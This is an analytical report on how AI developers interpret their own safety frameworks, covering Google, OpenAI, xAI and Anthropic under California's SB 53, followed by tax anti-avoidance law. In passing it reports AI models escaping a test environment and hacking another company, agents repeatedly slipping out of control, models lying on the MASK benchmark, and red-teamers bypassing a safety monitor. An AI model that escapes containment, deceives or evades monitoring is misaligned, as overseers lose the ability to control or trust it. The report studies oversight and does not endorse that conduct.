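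**Results will cluster just below the thresholds that trigger safeguards.** The evidence for this prediction comes mainly from rules with exact thresholds, such as the 50% test for a subsidiary, because the banks' capital formula had no single threshold. The prediction should therefore hold best for frameworks with numerical thresholds. Results spread evenly on both sides of a threshold would count against it, as would developers applying safeguards early when a result came close. A few results just below a threshold would not confirm it, because any steadily improving model has to pass through that range.

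**Developers will make their firmest promises where those promises constrain them least.** A developer that has to keep its promises has good reason to be exact about what it would do anyway and vague about anything that might delay a profitable model. It can also make its boldest promises where no regulator can enforce them. The prediction would fail if developers put clear, demanding commitments into the frameworks that the law enforces, and kept them there after they began to hurt the business.

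## Do AI developers read their own frameworks in their own favour?

Researchers could show that German banks favoured themselves because two banks often judged the same borrower. Nobody has a similar comparison for AI developers. The available evidence is a handful of public disputes in which a developer released or kept working on a model and outsiders argued that its framework, or a public pledge, required it to do more.

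### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sorted the ways a firm might work around the EU's AI Act into three tiers. A firm can try to stay outside the law's scope. If the law applies, the firm can claim an exemption or aim for a category with lighter duties.

The Act covers AI systems that work with some autonomy, so a firm might put an employee between the software and the final decision and argue that the software only gives advice. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the risk could remain. Yew and colleagues illustrate the use of exemptions with Japan, which used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Their example for categories is education, where the Act treats AI systems as high-risk. A firm could present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, and so face fewer obligations.

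Numerical limits give developers similar opportunities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Yew and colleagues cite earlier work that criticised compute limits as a gameable proxy for risk. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut training by a tenth and fall below the limit with a very similar model.

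When a duty depends on test results, a developer can choose the test and how to score it. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking exercise in 10% of its attempts. It will probably fail if the developer allows one attempt, but it has about an 81% chance of passing (1 − 0.9^16) if the developer allows 16 attempts and counts any success as a pass.

Yew and colleagues hypothesised this conduct but did not measure it. Their tiers are still a useful guide to where a developer might read its own framework in its own favour. It could decide that a release falls outside the framework, or that a model has not triggered a safeguard.

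### Google's "experimental" model

On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, for free, calling it its most capable yet but publishing no system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with the company's earlier promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than existing models. At the Seoul summit in 2024, it had promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments helped assess its models' risks.

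According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". Google also told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.

The card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release, together with a "Preview" version that was essentially the same model. Google later added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. In April, Google had not answered the question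 of whether the institute had tested it.

An exemption for experiments would make sense for a small trial with selected users, but this model was open to everyone, and the label did not reduce the risk of misuse. Google could say that it had tested the model before release and eventually published a report, and the White House promise, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, set no deadline. But the delay kept outsiders from examining the evidence during the first three weeks of public use. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, so that calling a public model experimental would not exempt it.

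OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This argument is more persuasive than Google's label, because a weaker model may add little risk if people can already use a stronger one. But it also lets a company move a model out of scope by releasing a better one.

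### Google's updated Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

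The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that their results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week and had its own model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

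Part of the jump in the score may have come from the extra reasoning time, but that would not help Google much, because the commitment depends on an increase in performance, whatever caused it. Google's second answer is a better defence, because the words Gallagher quotes require it to evaluate the model, and it may have done so before launch without publishing the results. This account of the case comes from a critic, and it does not establish when Google ran the additional tests or which model was behind Deep Think.

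### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguard

The next dispute was about whether a model had triggered a safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous ability, and a table lists the safeguards each threshold requires. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour the developer did not intend, for "large-scale internal deployment". The entry contains no further condition.

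On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

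The framework gives this reading some support. In the description of risks next to the list of safeguards, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of all other risks. The misalignment safeguards seem to be a response to that danger, so it is reasonable to think they were meant for autonomous models, although the list itself does not limit them to such models.

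The critics relied on the plain wording of the list. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). An outside reader's summary of the new framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had earlier listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of reaching High in cybersecurity, but added the word "probably". This suggests that the critics' reading was the more natural one, and that the doubt was not invented for the launch.

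OpenAI's defence is weaker on the facts than on the framework's wording. Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to know whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for this and had to rely on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

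The framework requires a Safeguards Report, in which staff set out the evidence that a model's protections are good enough. OpenAI lists lack of autonomy as one possible ground for trusting a model, so it could have accepted that the clause applied and tried to prove this claim to its Safety Advisory Group. Under its preferred reading, it did not have to prove anything in a report on internal use. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its internal monitoring, which did not work in real time, would not have been adequate for such a report.

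The timing also counts against OpenAI. The clause had been public for almost ten months, and OpenAI said it was ambiguous in the same document in which it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and argued that it should have clarified the wording before the release, which the law would have allowed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

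### The dispute over the "Critical" level

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

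In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, both thought at least one of the models appeared to reach the Critical threshold. Johnston admitted that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the threshold might require more serious flaws than those the models had exploited. The second test does not depend on severity, but someone still has to decide what counts as a new strategy or a well-defended target.

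OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) says that the company had assessed its previous models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved. It does not give a separate level for the other model, which was more capable and unreleased.

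The July dispute also reopened the February one. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked why OpenAI lacked the misalignment safeguards that even its own reading of the framework seemed to require. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described extensive monitoring of the work the company had considered riskiest, but acknowledged that this had not covered all training and other internal use in which models could operate tools.

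OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the July incident, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. It designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

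These steps were expensive, and OpenAI took the first of them before it had concluded that Astra was Critical, but they were not a complete halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development, as its framework required, but the framework's word for a Critical model is "halt". By the time OpenAI designated Astra Critical, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, so the halt requirement never applied to a model that OpenAI had formally called Critical.

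A company that wanted to avoid a halt could deliberately keep testing a model until its safeguards were ready and only then announce the result. The dates are consistent with that explanation, but also with an honest investigation that took three and a half weeks. The framework did little to prevent the problem. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18.

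### xAI's 50% limit

xAI's framework is a better place to look for results just below a threshold, because it contains a number. In August 2025 the company adopted a limit based on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. As Gallagher describes the rule, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a reported MASK score of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replied that the danger of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. Honesty also matters in coding, because a programmer needs to know whether the model ran a test or only claimed to.

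xAI could have had a good reason to treat coding models differently, but it should then have put the exception in the framework. On Gallagher's account, the rule covered any model, and the exception appeared only when a model failed by almost 22 percentage points.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. Chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction on a test with 1,000 questions. A second run could easily have put the model over the limit.

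This near miss fits the second prediction, but a single result cannot show clustering, or that xAI adjusted the model or the test to get below 50%. xAI also chose the limit itself. MASK is designed to provoke lies, so a model that lies in 49% of its tests will lie less often in normal use. Even so, a rule that allows xAI to release such a model is not very demanding.

### Safeguards without proof

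The GPT-5.3-Codex release is also some of the best evidence against the first prediction. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. The model had passed all three of the company's hacking benchmarks, but OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The model had also failed to solve any of the complex, multi-stage attacks in tests by Irregular, an outside security lab. A company looking for a reason to rate the model lower could have used that result.

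OpenAI also counted results cautiously. It gave the model 16 attempts at each simulated network attack and recorded a pass if any succeeded. The model passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also counts refusals to answer as successes, so that refusing cannot make a model seem less able.

Anthropic had set a similar precedent in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter measures against theft and misuse, although it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold for them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has nevertheless described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher says he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

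Precaution is easier when a company can still release the model. OpenAI already had misuse safeguards for models with High biological abilities, and it modelled part of its cyber monitoring on them. It could also decide itself whether the new safeguards were good enough. Hired testers found six methods that got past one of them, an automated monitor, on every harmful request in a trial set. The UK's AI Security Institute found another method in about ten hours, which worked on 78% of the harmful requests OpenAI supplied when each could be tried up to 200 times.

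OpenAI still concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It argued that such methods were hard to find and that it could detect and ban people who used them. That is a reasonable case for several layers of protection, but it also means that a developer can be strict about whether a model has reached a threshold and lenient about what the threshold then requires of the developer.

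OpenAI could not be sure that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber ability, but assumed that it did. It handled uncertainty about autonomy in the opposite way, concluding that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for it. The safeguards required by the cyber decision were ready for the launch, but those that OpenAI would have needed for long-range autonomy were not. OpenAI therefore appears to have read its framework in its own favour, but it had some evidence for treating the two abilities differently, because the model had passed the hacking benchmarks and, according to the company, had not shown autonomy on the substitute tests.

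### Creative compliance, plain breach or honest ambiguity?

Some of the disputes fit one of these descriptions better than others, and new evidence could change most of the classifications.

| Decision | Best description | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" without a system card | Creative compliance | A deadline in the pledge, which would make it a plain breach |
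| Google relied on earlier tests for the updated Deep Think | Unclear | The dates and contents of the additional tests |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards | Honest ambiguity, resolved in OpenAI's favour | Internal documents showing how staff had understood the clause before the launch |
| OpenAI did not call the models in the July incident Critical | Honest ambiguity | OpenAI's assessment of the unreleased model |
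| xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 above its 50% limit | Plain breach | An exception for coding models in the framework at the time |
| xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking just below the limit | Ordinary compliance | Signs that xAI had adjusted the model or the test to pass |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro release comes closest to creative compliance, because the label "experimental" changed the form of the release and little else. But nobody has published evidence that Google chose the label to delay the report. GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to classify. If the clause was meant for autonomous models and this one was not autonomous, OpenAI did not defeat the clause's purpose. If the critics' reading is right and OpenAI's own use of the model was large enough to count, the release was a plain breach.

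The first prediction, that developers will read scope and thresholds in their own favour, has mixed support. Google and xAI took favourable views of which releases their commitments covered, and OpenAI interpreted an inconvenient safeguard in its own favour. But when OpenAI and Anthropic were unsure whether a model had a dangerous ability, they sometimes assumed that it did. Developers may be most generous to themselves when a strict reading would stop a release or require something they have not built. The second prediction is essentially untested, since only xAI's two results involve a published numerical limit.

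All of this rests on six disputed decisions by three companies. The twelve companies with published frameworks must have made many other decisions about scope and thresholds that attracted no attention. The Midas Project and PauseAI look for broken promises, so their lists leave out releases in which a company followed its rules, whereas companies like to publicise their own caution. To find out how often developers favour themselves, researchers would need to examine every release over a fixed period and ask independent experts to judge each one from the evidence the company had at the time.

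## Do AI developers put their firmest promises where the law does not reach?

The third prediction was that developers would make their firmest promises where those promises constrain them least. Outsiders can check this more easily than how a company judges its own models, because the promises are public. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as their own policy. If the prediction is right, the more demanding commitments should be in each company's own policy, which the state cannot directly enforce.

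### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was the first safety framework any company adopted. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it cited this policy as an example of the practices the law would make compulsory. Companies would have to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" or pay penalties. Anthropic added that without the law, competition could give developers growing reasons to weaken their safety programmes.

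On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It could have named the Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework that the law requires. Anthropic said the new document would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

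Both documents sort models by how dangerous their abilities are, but they seem to differ in what each tier requires of the company. Under the voluntary policy as it stood that December, Anthropic had to apply a particular safeguard when a model reached a particular threshold, or pause. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In her view, the legally binding document is vague and leaves most decisions to the company, while the detailed commitments have no legal force.

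This is a critic's reading. In its own summary, Anthropic says only that the compliance framework "explains our approach to mitigations", which could describe firm requirements or a general outline. But Anthropic agrees that the voluntary policy is the one that may exceed what the law requires.

The binding compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than Anthropic's voluntary policy. The voluntary policy sets thresholds in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The compliance framework also deals with cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. But on Gallagher's account, it requires less of Anthropic than the voluntary policy does when a model turns out to be dangerous.

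In February 2026, version 3 of the voluntary policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky was explaining this change when he remarked on the pressure to declare models less capable. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

SB 53 would have allowed this change even if the voluntary policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, because a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. But the Attorney General could then have sued if Anthropic had broken its promise to pause while the promise was in force. Because Anthropic kept the policy separate from its legal framework, that promise was never enforceable under SB 53.

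The order of events makes this imperfect evidence for the prediction. Anthropic made its promise to pause before any such law existed, so it did not choose to put the promise beyond the law's reach. But it declined to bring the promise under the law, and withdrew it less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The voluntary policy still contains measures that SB 53 does not require. For example, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a procedure for outside experts to review the company's risk reports.

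### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement on May 28, 2026, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework would remain the "foundation" of its approach and include practices that go beyond legal requirements. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* itself, OpenAI wrote that it had designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements".

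The thresholds are much the same in both. OpenAI copied its description of a model that can help novices make a biological weapon almost word for word, changing the label from "High" to "Tier 2". The two documents differ more in what OpenAI must do about a dangerous model:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding under SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber threshold | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
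| Safeguards | A list for each threshold | "Appropriate" safeguards, with no list for each tier |
| Release | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Only if the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Development at the highest cyber threshold | OpenAI must halt it until it has specified strong enough safeguards | No express duty to halt |
| Loss of control | Not one of the three tracked categories | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

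A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could hardly arise under the binding document, because OpenAI did not tie any safeguard to a particular tier there. The document does say that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This could imply that OpenAI would stop work on a model whose risk was not acceptable, but an explicit promise to "halt" would give a prosecutor a much stronger case.

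OpenAI was far more exact about other subjects. It wrote that it encrypts the files containing its unreleased models, requires several people to approve access to them, and has outside auditors check its security. It also says it will review the framework and publish changes on the schedule that SB 53 already requires. By contrast, it "may" consult outside experts about a model's risks, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment". This fits the prediction that developers would be precise about what they already do and vague about what might delay a release. But security against theft matters, and it is easier to describe exactly than the safeguards for a model that nobody has built yet.

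OpenAI's precautions with Astra showed that the voluntary document has placed some burden on the company. A promise that no regulator can enforce directly may still influence what a company does.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project was particularly concerned about loss of control, the risk that people become unable to direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment two months earlier.

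OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the Frontier Governance Framework "explains how" its practices align with the law. This answer is weak because OpenAI wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California act, which requires a company to comply with that framework as well as publish it.

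If the allegation is right, this was a plain breach. The British employers who paid staff in wine had changed how they paid so that they could show they had kept to the wording of a rule. A company that doesn't publish an assessment it promised to publish has made no such change and can't claim to have kept to the wording of its promise.

However, OpenAI's wording is looser than the accusation suggests. OpenAI set out tiers for only three of the four risk categories and did not tie safeguards to them, whereas Forlini describes a commitment to give each model a tier in all four, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but it did not expressly promise to publish the tier numbers.

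For cyberattacks, OpenAI could argue that it published those details under another name. Readers who knew that Astra was Critical under the Preparedness Framework could work out that it was probably Tier 3. OpenAI's conduct on loss of control is harder to defend, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI wrote in the binding document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. Either it made no estimate for Astra, and so did not do what it had said it was doing, or it made one but did not publish the details, and so broke its promise to do so. Its best defence would probably be that tests of deceptive or disobedient behaviour elsewhere in its system cards count as the details.

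A missing risk assessment summary may also be a problem for OpenAI, even if its framework is vague. As Anthropic described the bill in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release powerful new models.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, but apparently not over the tiers. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September about incidents involving its models, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring at the time whether the wider industry complied with state law.

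The news reports on the suit cover the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face and do not mention the tiers. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

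The case could still affect voluntary promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. If a court accepts that such assurances can be deceptive under unfair competition law, a developer could be liable for a promise it left out of its SB 53 framework. But the state would have to show that the promise misled people, which is harder than showing that the company failed to follow its framework.

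### Vagueness in twelve frameworks

Two companies are too few to show how the whole industry writes its promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve developers for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, weighted them, and scored every framework on each. They also published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

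Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The answer was 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap varied a lot between the four parts of the assessment:

| Part | What it covers | Median | Best practices combined |
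|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk and thresholds | 17% | 28% |

Even the best practices on analysing risk score only 28%, so the science may not yet allow much better. Limits in the science can't explain the results for governance, though. A company can name a person who can stop a release without any scientific progress, and some companies have written much clearer rules about this than others. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

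Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

These scores date from 2025, before a company could owe a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its framework, so fear of that penalty can't be the main reason for the vague wording. The scores also suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies may leave a great deal open even if they are firmer than the companies' legal frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company could still score poorly. They also acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

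### What a careful lawyer would advise

Developers have an ordinary reason to promise less in a binding document. Suppose a developer says it will run a certain test before every release, and one team forgets. The company will be embarrassed if the promise is in a voluntary policy, but it could owe a penalty if the promise is in the legal framework. A lawyer would tell even a sincere client to limit the legal framework to promises it is sure to keep.

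Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework also makes it easier to experiment. Anthropic published five versions of its voluntary policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. If that policy had been its legal framework, the company would have had to justify every material change, and it could have owed penalties for breaking a version it was about to replace.

Even the decision to drop the pause has defenders. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

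Either the lawyer's advice or a wish to escape the law could explain why there are two documents. A company worried only about penalties for honest mistakes should keep a voluntary promise even when that becomes difficult. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, while OpenAI at least partly followed its own policy with Astra. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. OpenAI had strong reason to look responsible after the Hugging Face attack, but a company that wanted only to keep an easy law would be unlikely to ask for a stricter one.

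It is also unclear whether a thin legal framework defeats the purpose of SB 53. The legislature said it wanted more transparency, and a reader learns more from two public documents than from one. Neither company hid which document was which. But Anthropic had praised the act for making developers accountable for their commitments, and the act can't do that if the commitments that matter are outside the legal framework. If accountability is the act's purpose, the arrangement comes close to creative compliance.

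The documents support fairly well the prediction that developers put their firmest promises where the law does not reach, whatever their motives. OpenAI's only express duty to halt development is in its voluntary policy, and Anthropic's promise to pause was also in a voluntary policy. This is a problem for any law that enforces whatever a company has written, because such a law penalizes companies for breaking promises but not for leaving them out.

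Suppose a developer releases four models a year and has a 95% chance of keeping a promise each time. If every failure brought the maximum penalty of $1 million, the promise would cost the developer an average of 4 × 5% × $1 million = $200,000 a year. Under the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill, the average cost would be $2 million a year. A higher penalty gives the developer more reason to keep the promise, but also makes it less attractive to promise anything in the first place.

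SB 53 does limit how much a developer can leave out, because the framework must address ten topics. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how much detail it must give on each. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, has argued that the act's flexibility may be a strength, since the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards. Gallagher replies that independent audits won't help much if the standards have little substance. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

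## Do purpose clauses and general anti-avoidance rules stop creative compliance?

A precise tax rule can't stop a scheme it doesn't cover, and a law that enforces only what a company has written has the same limit. Judges and lawmakers have tried to catch unforeseen schemes by looking to the law's purpose. Judges can put substance over form, judging an arrangement by its real effect rather than its legal form. Lawmakers can add a purpose clause, which states what a set of rules is for and tells readers to interpret them accordingly. They can also pass a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets an authority disregard an arrangement that meets the specific rules but abuses them.

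### The Ramsay case

In the early 1970s, W. T. Ramsay, a British farming company, made a taxable gain of nearly £190,000 on a farm. It then bought a ready-made scheme from the Rossminster group to produce a matching loss. The scheme involved two loans, a share issue, two liquidations and several sales between companies that Ramsay or the promoters controlled.

Ramsay bought shares in a company and lent it money through two equal loans at 11% interest. Ramsay then raised the interest on one loan to 22% and cut the interest on the other to zero. The 22% loan became much more valuable, and Ramsay sold it at a profit. The company that owed the loan was worse off by about the same amount, so Ramsay's shares in it lost value, and apart from the fees Ramsay was about as rich as before. But it claimed that the profit on the loan was exempt from tax, while the loss on the shares cancelled its gain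 on the farm.

Each step was legally valid, so Ramsay would have won if the judges had considered the steps separately. In 1981 the House of Lords considered them together and found no real loss, noting that the whole series was "all over by lunch" and had "no business purpose". Three years later, in *Furniss v Dawson*, the House extended this approach to a planned series that was not circular, and disregarded a step that the taxpayers had inserted only to save tax.

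Tax planners studied these judgments for new rules. McBarnet found that, besides recording a business purpose in the minutes, they spread the steps over a longer period and added contingencies, so that nobody could say the outcome was certain from the start. This worked for a time. In *Craven v White* (1988), the Lords refused to combine steps when the later ones were still uncertain when the first was taken. They held only in 2004, in *Scottish Provident*, that a contingency made no difference if the parties had added it deliberately and it had no commercial relevance.

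British judges now treat Ramsay as a way of reading any tax statute. They interpret the words in light of their purpose and then take a realistic view of the transaction, as the tax adviser Bill Dodwell explains in *Spirit of the law* (2015). But judges have sometimes been unable to work out what a provision was for. In other cases the words are clear but have an effect that Parliament probably never imagined, and Britain's general anti-avoidance rule is meant for these cases.

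### Four national anti-avoidance rules

Australia's present rule dates from 1981 and replaced an older one that the courts had read narrowly. It poses three questions:

1. Was there a scheme, which can be almost any plan or course of action?
2. Did the taxpayer obtain a tax benefit, compared with what would reasonably have happened without the scheme?
3. Do eight listed factors show that someone took part for the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining that benefit?

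The factors for judging a scheme's purpose include its timing, any difference between its form and its substance, and whether anyone's financial position really changed. The test is objective, so a business purpose recorded in the minutes doesn't settle the matter. If the purpose test and the rule's other two requirements are met, the tax commissioner can cancel the tax benefit.

A profitable deal can still fail this test. The Australian company Spotless deposited A$40 million in the Cook Islands at a lower interest rate than it could have earned at home, because it expected a higher return after tax. In 1996 the High Court held that saving tax was the company's dominant purpose.

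Many people take acceptable steps mainly to save tax, such as opening a tax-free savings account. A test based only on the taxpayer's purpose would catch these steps. Australia's general anti-avoidance rule therefore excludes tax benefits that come from choices the tax law expressly offers.

The UK's 2013 rule deals with this by also considering the law's purpose. An official must first show that it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes. The official must then show that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions. Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test, because a judge who thinks the scheme was unreasonable must still find for the taxpayer if reasonable, well-informed people could honestly disagree.

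Before the British tax authority can apply the rule, it must ask an independent advisory panel for its opinion. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but they must take it into account. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that had rewarded staff with gold bullion, much as other employers had used fine wine to avoid national insurance. The panel found the arrangement unreasonable.

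American judges developed an "economic substance" doctrine over many decades, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Expected profit doesn't count if it is too small relative to the tax saving, as when a company expects to earn $10,000 before tax from a deal that saves it $1 million in tax.

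The American penalty is unusually strict. A taxpayer that fails either test owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if it did not disclose the transaction. It cannot avoid the penalty by showing that it relied on a lawyer's opinion. In these cases Congress removed much of the protection that McBarnet called "fraud insurance".

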